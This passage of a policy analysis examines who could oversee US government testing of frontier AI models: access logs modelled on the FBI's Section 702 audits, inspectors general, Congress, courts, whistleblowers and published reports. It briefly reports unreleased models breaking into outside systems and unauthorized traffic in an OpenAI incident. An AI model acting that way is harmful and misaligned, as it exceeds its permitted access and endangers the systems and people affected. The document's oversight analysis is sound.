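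| Whistleblower | Whatever the job reveals | Nothing | Usually the employer | Only approved recipients may hear secrets |
| Reader of public reports | What the overseer publishes | Nothing | Nobody | Secret findings are missing |

### Access logs and the FBI's searches

Compliance staff can compare an agency's access log with the purposes its access agreement allows. No American agency has published such a comparison for an AI model, but the FBI's use of surveillance data provides a long record of what reviewers can do with logs.

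Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each person. The collection includes messages from Americans who write to them, and the FBI can search part of it for an American's name or email address. A special court approves the rules in secret every year, and Justice Department lawyers check samples of the searches.

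Those checks uncovered a great deal of abuse. In a 2022 ruling, released in 2023, the court described more than 278,000 improper searches. In one case, an analyst searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

Starting in 2021, the FBI stopped including this data in staff searches by default and required a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. In 2024 Congress required a supervisor or lawyer to approve nearly every search for information about an American. The intelligence director's annual statistics show the effect of these changes.

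| Twelve months to the end of November | FBI searches for Americans |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |

The fall slightly overstates the improvement, because one investigation into attacks on critical infrastructure accounted for more than half of the searches originally reported for 2021. But the FBI's own audits also found that the share of searches that followed the rules rose from 82% before the 2021 changes to 96% afterwards. In October 2025 the Justice Department's inspector general concluded that the widespread abuse had stopped.

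Several watchdogs achieved this together. Lawyers found the violations in the logs, judges described them in rulings, and Congress had to reconsider the law every few years because it would otherwise expire. This is quite close to Hurwicz's circle, but it was slow. The court criticized the FBI's searches in 2018, three years before the main changes.

Logs can also fail. In 2024 Justice Department lawyers learned that a filter in the FBI's software let staff look up Americans without leaving a record of the search. In 2025 the FBI's director, Kash Patel, closed the internal office that had carried out the audits and moved its work to another division.

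An AI testing office could copy the better parts of this system. Testers would write down a reason before using a model without safeguards, and a second person would approve anything outside the agreed tests. Someone outside the office would have to check that every way of accessing the model creates a record.

### Inspectors general

An inspector general works inside a department but reports to Congress as well as to the secretary. The Commerce Department's inspector general could read CAISI's test records, interview its staff and subpoena documents from a developer, but could not stop a model's release or overrule the secretary. The inspector general would probably have to borrow experts to judge whether a test was sound.

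The defense secretary can halt an investigation by the department's inspector general to protect national security, but must tell Congress why. The commerce secretary has no such power. This is another reason to prefer a civilian access holder, besides the NSA's conflict of interest as both a tester and a user of models.

The president can dismiss most inspectors general but must give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons. In January 2025 Trump dismissed 17 without notice, citing only "changing priorities", according to the Washington Examiner's *Federal judge declines to reinstate eight inspectors general fired by Trump*. Eight of them sued, led by Robert Storch of the Defense Department.

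In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that Trump had broken the law but refused to give the inspectors general he had fired their jobs back. Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) reported her reasoning that even if the notice rule is constitutional, it would only have kept them in office for another 30 days, and losing that time was not irreparable harm. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* lists the case as ongoing. Mark Greenblatt, whom Trump had dismissed as the Interior Department's inspector general, hoped the ruling would lead Congress to strengthen protections for inspectors general, according to Government Executive (2025).

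Stronger protection against dismissal might not survive in court after *Trump v. Slaughter*, although inspectors general mostly investigate and report, and the justices left more room to protect officials who do that kind of work. Congress has had more success in limiting who can replace a dismissed inspector general. Since 2022 an acting inspector general has normally had to come from the staff of an inspector general's office, which makes it harder for a president to install a political ally. The thirty days' notice required before a dismissal can also matter more for AI than it did to Judge Reyes, because an entire review under Executive Order 14409 lasts no more than thirty days.

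### The Government Accountability Office and the privacy board

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) works for Congress, so the president cannot dismiss its head, the comptroller general, who serves a single 15-year term. That makes the GAO the most secure of the investigators. But Congress can remove the comptroller general, and the Supreme Court held in 1986 that an officer whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. The GAO could report that a secretary had blocked a model for political reasons, but Congress could not give it the power to lift the block.

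The GAO's access to records is also weaker in practice than in law. In 2002 it sued for the records of an energy task force led by Vice President Dick Cheney, and a judge dismissed the case. Intelligence agencies have long resisted its audits. The July FRONTIER Act would require the GAO to study private auditors every year. Congress could easily extend that study to the commerce secretary's emergency orders, which are the greatest power in the bill.

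The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board was created to look at secret programmes. The Senate confirms its five members, and their staff have security clearances. Much of what the public knows about the Section 702 programme comes from the board's 2014 and 2023 reports. Its remit covers counterterrorism, so it could examine an agency that used a frontier model to search for terrorists, but probably not one that tested a model for hacking ability.

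The board needs three members to make decisions. In January 2025 Trump dismissed its three Democrats, leaving one Republican. The staff could continue some existing work, but the board could no longer open investigations or issue reports of its own. A judge ruled in May that the dismissals were illegal, but an appeals court suspended that ruling in July. The board had also lacked a quorum for much of Trump's first term because of vacancies.

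If Congress gave this board the job of checking AI access, the board would need a wider remit and a rule for periods without a quorum. For example, any remaining member could act alone to inspect records and report to Congress. This would prevent a president from stopping the board's work by removing just three people, though it would not protect the remaining member from dismissal.

### The senators' letter

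A congressional committee can hold hearings, subpoena witnesses and cut an agency's budget. But the majority party normally controls the subpoenas, so Congress checks a president least when the president's party controls it. The five senators who wrote to the administration on 3 August 2026 were all Democrats and so in the minority.

Their U.S. Senate letter contained nine questions. Besides asking who decides and how a company can appeal, they asked what legal authority officials relied on when informally telling a developer to change a model, especially if the alternative was export controls. They also asked how officials recorded such requests under public records laws. Other questions covered how the government would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a truly dangerous ability and how it would treat developers with similar models alike. They allowed 30 days for an unclassified reply,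 with a classified annex if necessary.

There was no public sign of a reply by early December. Fortune (2026) reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic attended a closed-door meeting the day after the senators wrote, and had already edited a draft of the review framework. The companies under review knew more about the rules than the Intelligence Committee members who were publicly asking about them.

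Republican Senator Jim Banks of Indiana also wrote to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 5 August about unreleased models, after several had broken into outside systems. His office's *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (2026) describes the letter as encouragement to improve the government's visibility into such models. Whether a letter from either party has any effect depends on the recipient's goodwill.

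### Committees in the new Congress

From 3 January 2027 Democrats will control both chambers and can issue subpoenas to get answers to the August questions. Zoe Lofgren of California is likely to lead the House Science Committee, which oversees NIST and therefore CAISI. In FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'*, she named artificial intelligence as one of her priorities and said the committee might write stricter rules on how agencies spend their money.

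The Rio Times' *US Democrats' Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026) points out that a committee chair can demand documents but cannot force the administration to hand them over. Congress can ask a court to enforce a subpoena, which may take years, or refer the refusal to prosecutors, who work for the president. Controlling the budget is often more effective, but cutting CAISI's money to punish the White House would hurt the testers.

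A majority can also use secrecy as an excuse to leave out a committee it finds inconvenient. In late November 2026 House Republicans dropped the Intelligence Committee from the interviews with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, saying it would hold a separate classified session. The committee's senior Democrat, Jim Himes, objected, and a Democratic spokesperson said the chairman had not yet formally requested that session, according to International Business Times' *House Intelligence Committee Is Dropped From Jensen Huang Hearing* (2026). It was reasonable to worry that witnesses might reveal secrets in an unclassified interview, but the committee with the most relevant briefings was absent from the questioning.

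Several Democrats want a new committee that deals only with AI. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona asked for a bipartisan Senate select committee on 9 September, and Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for one on 24 September. Luján's committee would hold hearings and coordinate the work of existing committees without replacing them, as Keith (2026) reported in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*. Luján did not specify its members or exact jurisdiction.

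In November John Hickenlooper of Colorado urged both candidates for Senate Democratic leader to create a select committee. One of them, Chris Van Hollen, preferred a joint committee of both chambers. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, said taking AI away from the existing committees "makes no sense", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Van Hollen lost the leadership vote on 1 December to Chuck Schumer, who has not said where he stands. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming House chairs are lobbying against a select panel to protect their jurisdictions.

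Each chamber of Congress can set up its own select committee without the president's signature. This is a large advantage over any other new watchdog, because Trump could veto a new board or office. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) notes that he has resisted anything that might hinder the industry. But a committee would add little unless it had subpoena power, technical staff with clearances and a legal right to prompt notice. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reports that earlier working groups and committees on AI produced road maps and basic proposals but no laws.

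A stronger version has a precedent in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had nine members from each chamber and oversaw the American nuclear programme from 1946 to 1977. The law required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", including about secrets. The committee understood its subject better than most of Congress. It also came to promote nuclear power, and critics thought it too close to the agency and the industry it was supposed to watch. Congress eventually divided its work among several committees.

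The same could happen with AI. Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party's AI Plan* cites campaign records showing that members of a five-person Democratic commission on AI received considerable support from the industry's donors. The technology investor Ron Conway and his wife gave one member, Lofgren, $14,000 for her campaign and $44,000 for a fundraising committee. Leading the Future, a political fund that backs the AI industry, endorsed another, Josh Gottheimer. Donations do not prove that anyone changed a vote, and Gottheimer later sponsored a bill for mandatory reviews. But a single AI committee would give donors fewer people to win over, which is an argument for keeping the older committees involved.

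More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess the causes of AI incidents quickly and advise Congress. As an informal group, it has no subpoena power, so it will depend on what companies and officials choose to tell it.

### Courts and the right to sue

Federal judges serve for life and can order an official to hand over evidence or restore access to a model. But they can act only when someone with a legal stake brings a case. A clause in Executive Order 14409 makes it harder to bring one by denying enforceable rights, so a company could not sue under the order even if officials gave early access only to a rival's customers.

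Presidents routinely include this clause in their orders, and it does not prevent a developer from arguing that officials exceeded a statute or punished the company for its speech, as Anthropic did in its case against the Pentagon. The export control statute is a bigger obstacle because it exempts most decisions made under it from the ordinary law on judicial review. A company in Anthropic's position in June would have had to show that Commerce had clearly exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

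A government that restricts models for a few weeks at a time may also never have to defend the restrictions in court. The one company that sued over the June controls dropped its case when Commerce lifted them. Congress could let a court rule on a restriction after it has ended, so that the next developer would know what the law allows.

Judges can examine classified evidence in private, but the government can invoke the state secrets privilege to keep it out of a case. The surveillance court partly solves this problem. Its judges have access to secrets, review the Section 702 rules every year without waiting for a lawsuit, and can appoint an outside lawyer to argue against the government. A similar court could check once a year whether an agency had used its access to AI models only for the agreed purposes. But it would hear mainly from the government and would also depend on complete logs.

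### Whistleblowers

An evaluator inside the testing office may be the first to notice a problem. American law protects most civilian federal employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. They can go to an inspector general, Congress or the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates retaliation, but the law does not protect them if they give secret information to a newspaper.

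This protection has become less certain. The administration has dismissed hundreds of officials and employees by invoking the president's constitutional powers instead of following civil service laws. In March 2026 the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, accepted that argument for a class of lower-ranking officers. A lawyer for two of the dismissed officials warned that it could let the president fire every civil servant at will, according to CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test*.

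In October, Judge Jesse Furman in New York rejected the administration's reasoning, as Wagner (2026) reported in *Judge*. The question will probably reach the Supreme Court. Until the justices settle it, an evaluator at CAISI cannot be sure that a law against retaliation would protect their job.

Staff at the NSA and other intelligence agencies use a separate channel, taking an urgent complaint to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The agency's head then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence held back a complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine, on the Justice Department's advice. Congress found out because the inspector general told the committees that a complaint existed, without revealing its contents. Trump dismissed that inspector general the following year.

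Employees of AI companies have much less protection. The July FRONTIER Act would let members of the public, including a developer's own staff, report incidents through a confidential channel, but it would not stop the developer from firing employees who do. The June draft had strong protections that covered the whole industry and that no employment contract could remove. California's SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage serious risks at large developers, but a worker in another state may have nothing comparable. Restoring the June language would take a few lines, and without it employees may be too afraid of being fired to use the channel.

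### Public reports

Published findings let outsiders check all the other overseers. Anyone can compare the findings with a developer's claims or ask why a test from last year no longer appears. The FBI's search figures became public because a statute required it, but no statute required CAISI's reports to be published when officials stopped them in June 2026.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, October 2026) proposes that governments classify the content of a decision record but never the fact that it exists. Under this rule, CAISI would publish how many models it tested each quarter, how many tests found a serious danger, and how many of those findings led a developer or an official to change anything. None of these figures would help an attacker. In 2026 the public knew only the number of models tested, and only up to May.

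### Naming the person who can say no

*Who Can Say No?* is mostly about AI companies, but it applies the same three questions to governments. Who inside the organization can stop a decision, and who answers for letting it go ahead? Who outside can check it, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI helps to build AI faster than anyone can check the results? An adequate answer includes a named person, a date, a number others can measure, and a power to stop that someone has used or tested. An organization that has never tested its power to stop should say so.

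The US government's conduct in June 2026 does poorly on this test. The date of the order against Anthropic is clear, and the government had the power to stop a model. But although Lutnick signed the order, others may have made the decision. CAISI did not say how often its findings had changed a decision, and nobody outside the executive branch could quickly stop the government.

Rosenbacke and colleagues want each developer to have a resident supervisor, paid from a pooled fund, who can halt certain actions, such as a large training run or the release of a very capable model. They also want companies to publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. The checking time would be just as useful for a government office. In OpenAI's July incident, engineers had noticed some of the unauthorized traffic in May but took about two months to understand its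 significance.

A separate body of five to seven people would judge the answers. It could not stop anything, and no contributor could supply more than 20% of its budget. If the five major American developers were the only contributors, each would have to pay exactly a fifth, and if one left, the other four could not cover the full budget within the cap. The plan therefore depends on contributions from large investors, who have their own reasons to want the companies to succeed.

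The supervisor's power would at first rest on a contract, which a developer could leave when supervision mattered most. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede this and say lasting oversight needs a statute. Their fifty historical parallels, from football referees to the Royal Mint's coin tests, make the idea easy to grasp but, as they acknowledge, are not evidence that it would work for AI. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review.

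Their most useful suggestion for a government is to record decisions not to act. Swiss regulators had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had worried about the bank for years, but they never used the strongest of those powers before it collapsed in 2023. An AI overseer could fail in the same way without doing anything illegal. If officials had to write down why they let a model through after a bad test, a watchdog could examine their reasons.

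The paper is less hopeful than Hurwicz about the regress in which every overseer needs another overseer, concluding that there is "no last checker, only the next one". The body it proposes would publish its own mistakes and dissolve if no company or fund took part within two years.

### Safeguards against the state

Most proposals focus on the risk that an overseer will be too lenient with the industry. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) also considers the risk that officials will use a safety system to spy on companies, demand backdoors into their models or punish those that fall out of favour. The July 2026 paper proposes a system borrowed from bank regulation. Developers would give a government coordinator any dangerous findings about the models they use internally. The coordinator would pass these findings to specialist groups and look for patterns across companies. Riskier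 models would need more testing and tighter controls.

Mehta suggests five protections against abuse. The law would limit what officials may do with the reports and punish other uses. Companies would not have to send model weights, customer data or commercially sensitive details. A board with members from the companies and civil society would publish reports on who had looked at the data. Companies could challenge important decisions in court, and the system would expire unless Congress renewed it.

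Events in 2025 and 2026 suggest that some of these checks would work better than others. Judicial review would have helped Anthropic in June. Expiry dates pushed Congress to reform Section 702, but they can also end a useful programme by accident. For example, a law that encouraged companies to share information about cyberattacks lapsed in October 2025 because Congress did not renew it in time.

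The board looks weaker. If the president could dismiss its members, it could lose its quorum overnight, as the privacy board did. Giving the companies seats might also bring back the capture that Mehta wants to avoid. Limits on data use have a similar weakness, because the Justice Department, which would normally prosecute an official who broke them, answers to the same president.

Keeping model weights out of the system reduces what a hostile official could steal or misuse. But it makes officials rely more on what companies tell them, and some tests need deep access. A sensible compromise would be to limit the detail in routine reports and require a separate, logged request for anything more.

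Mehta tentatively assigns the legal work to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that issued the June controls. Developers might hesitate to report a weakness to an office that could cut off their foreign customers the same day. Mehta accepts that the safeguards only reduce the danger, and that a system companies join voluntarily under a friendly government could pass to a hostile government with its structure unchanged.

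### A suppressed finding

Suppose that twelve days before a model's planned release, an evaluator discovers that it can take over the software that controls a city's water treatment. The next day, the evaluator's superior says to leave the result out of the report and not to discuss it. The superior might want to please the company, or might be acting for an agency that wants to use the ability itself.

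In a department, only the evaluator, a few colleagues and the superior know about the test at first. The developer may be able to see it in its own records, but has little reason to announce it. If the evaluator goes to the Commerce Department's inspector general on Wednesday, and the inspector general acts unusually quickly, a warning could reach the secretary on Friday. The secretary then has seven days to pass it to Congress, so the committees might not hear of it until the following Friday, the day before the release.

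If the information is not classified, the law allows the evaluator to save time by going directly to the House Science Committee. The committee could call the secretary that afternoon or hold a hearing the next week, but it could not stop the release. Under a law like the July FRONTIER Act, only the secretary could do that, and a secretary who gave the original order would not want to. A court could not help either, because the people who drink the water do not know they have a reason to sue.

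**In a commission,** the evaluator can approach any of the five members. Suppose the chair gave the order and the two opposition members hear about it on Wednesday. If two members can order a test or publish a finding, as suggested earlier, they could have colleagues repeat the test by Friday. They would then need one more vote to suspend the model briefly, with a week to spare.

This is the best of the three outcomes, but it depends on the opposition seats being filled. If the president has dismissed the opposition members, the evaluator can again turn only to the inspector general and Congress. The chair could also order staff not to speak to the other members, so the law should give every member direct access to test results.

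**In an industry-funded body**, the evaluator is a private employee, so the law that protects federal whistleblowers normally does not apply. There may be no inspector general, and the public cannot use the Freedom of Information Act to request the body's records. The evaluator could tell an independent board member or the government agency that supervises the body. That agency could demand the test results and, if Congress had given it the power, stop the release within days. But the evaluator might lose a well-paid job and struggle to find another in an industry with so few employers.

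Licensed auditors under the July FRONTIER Act would be in a slightly better position. Their firm would have to refer such a danger to the commerce secretary or risk its licence, which would give a superior a strong reason not to order silence. But the bill would not protect an employee who reported the danger over the superior's head.

In each case the danger stays hidden unless one person takes a risk. Congress could change that by requiring the testing system to send every completed result automatically to someone outside the superior's control. A department's results could go to the inspector general and the relevant committees, a commission's to all its members, and an industry-funded body's to the agency that supervises it. The superior could add an objection but not delete the result. The water treatment finding would then have reached others on Monday, before the order to keep quiet.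 A superior who suspected what a test might find could still cancel it, so the system would also have to record planned tests that never took place.
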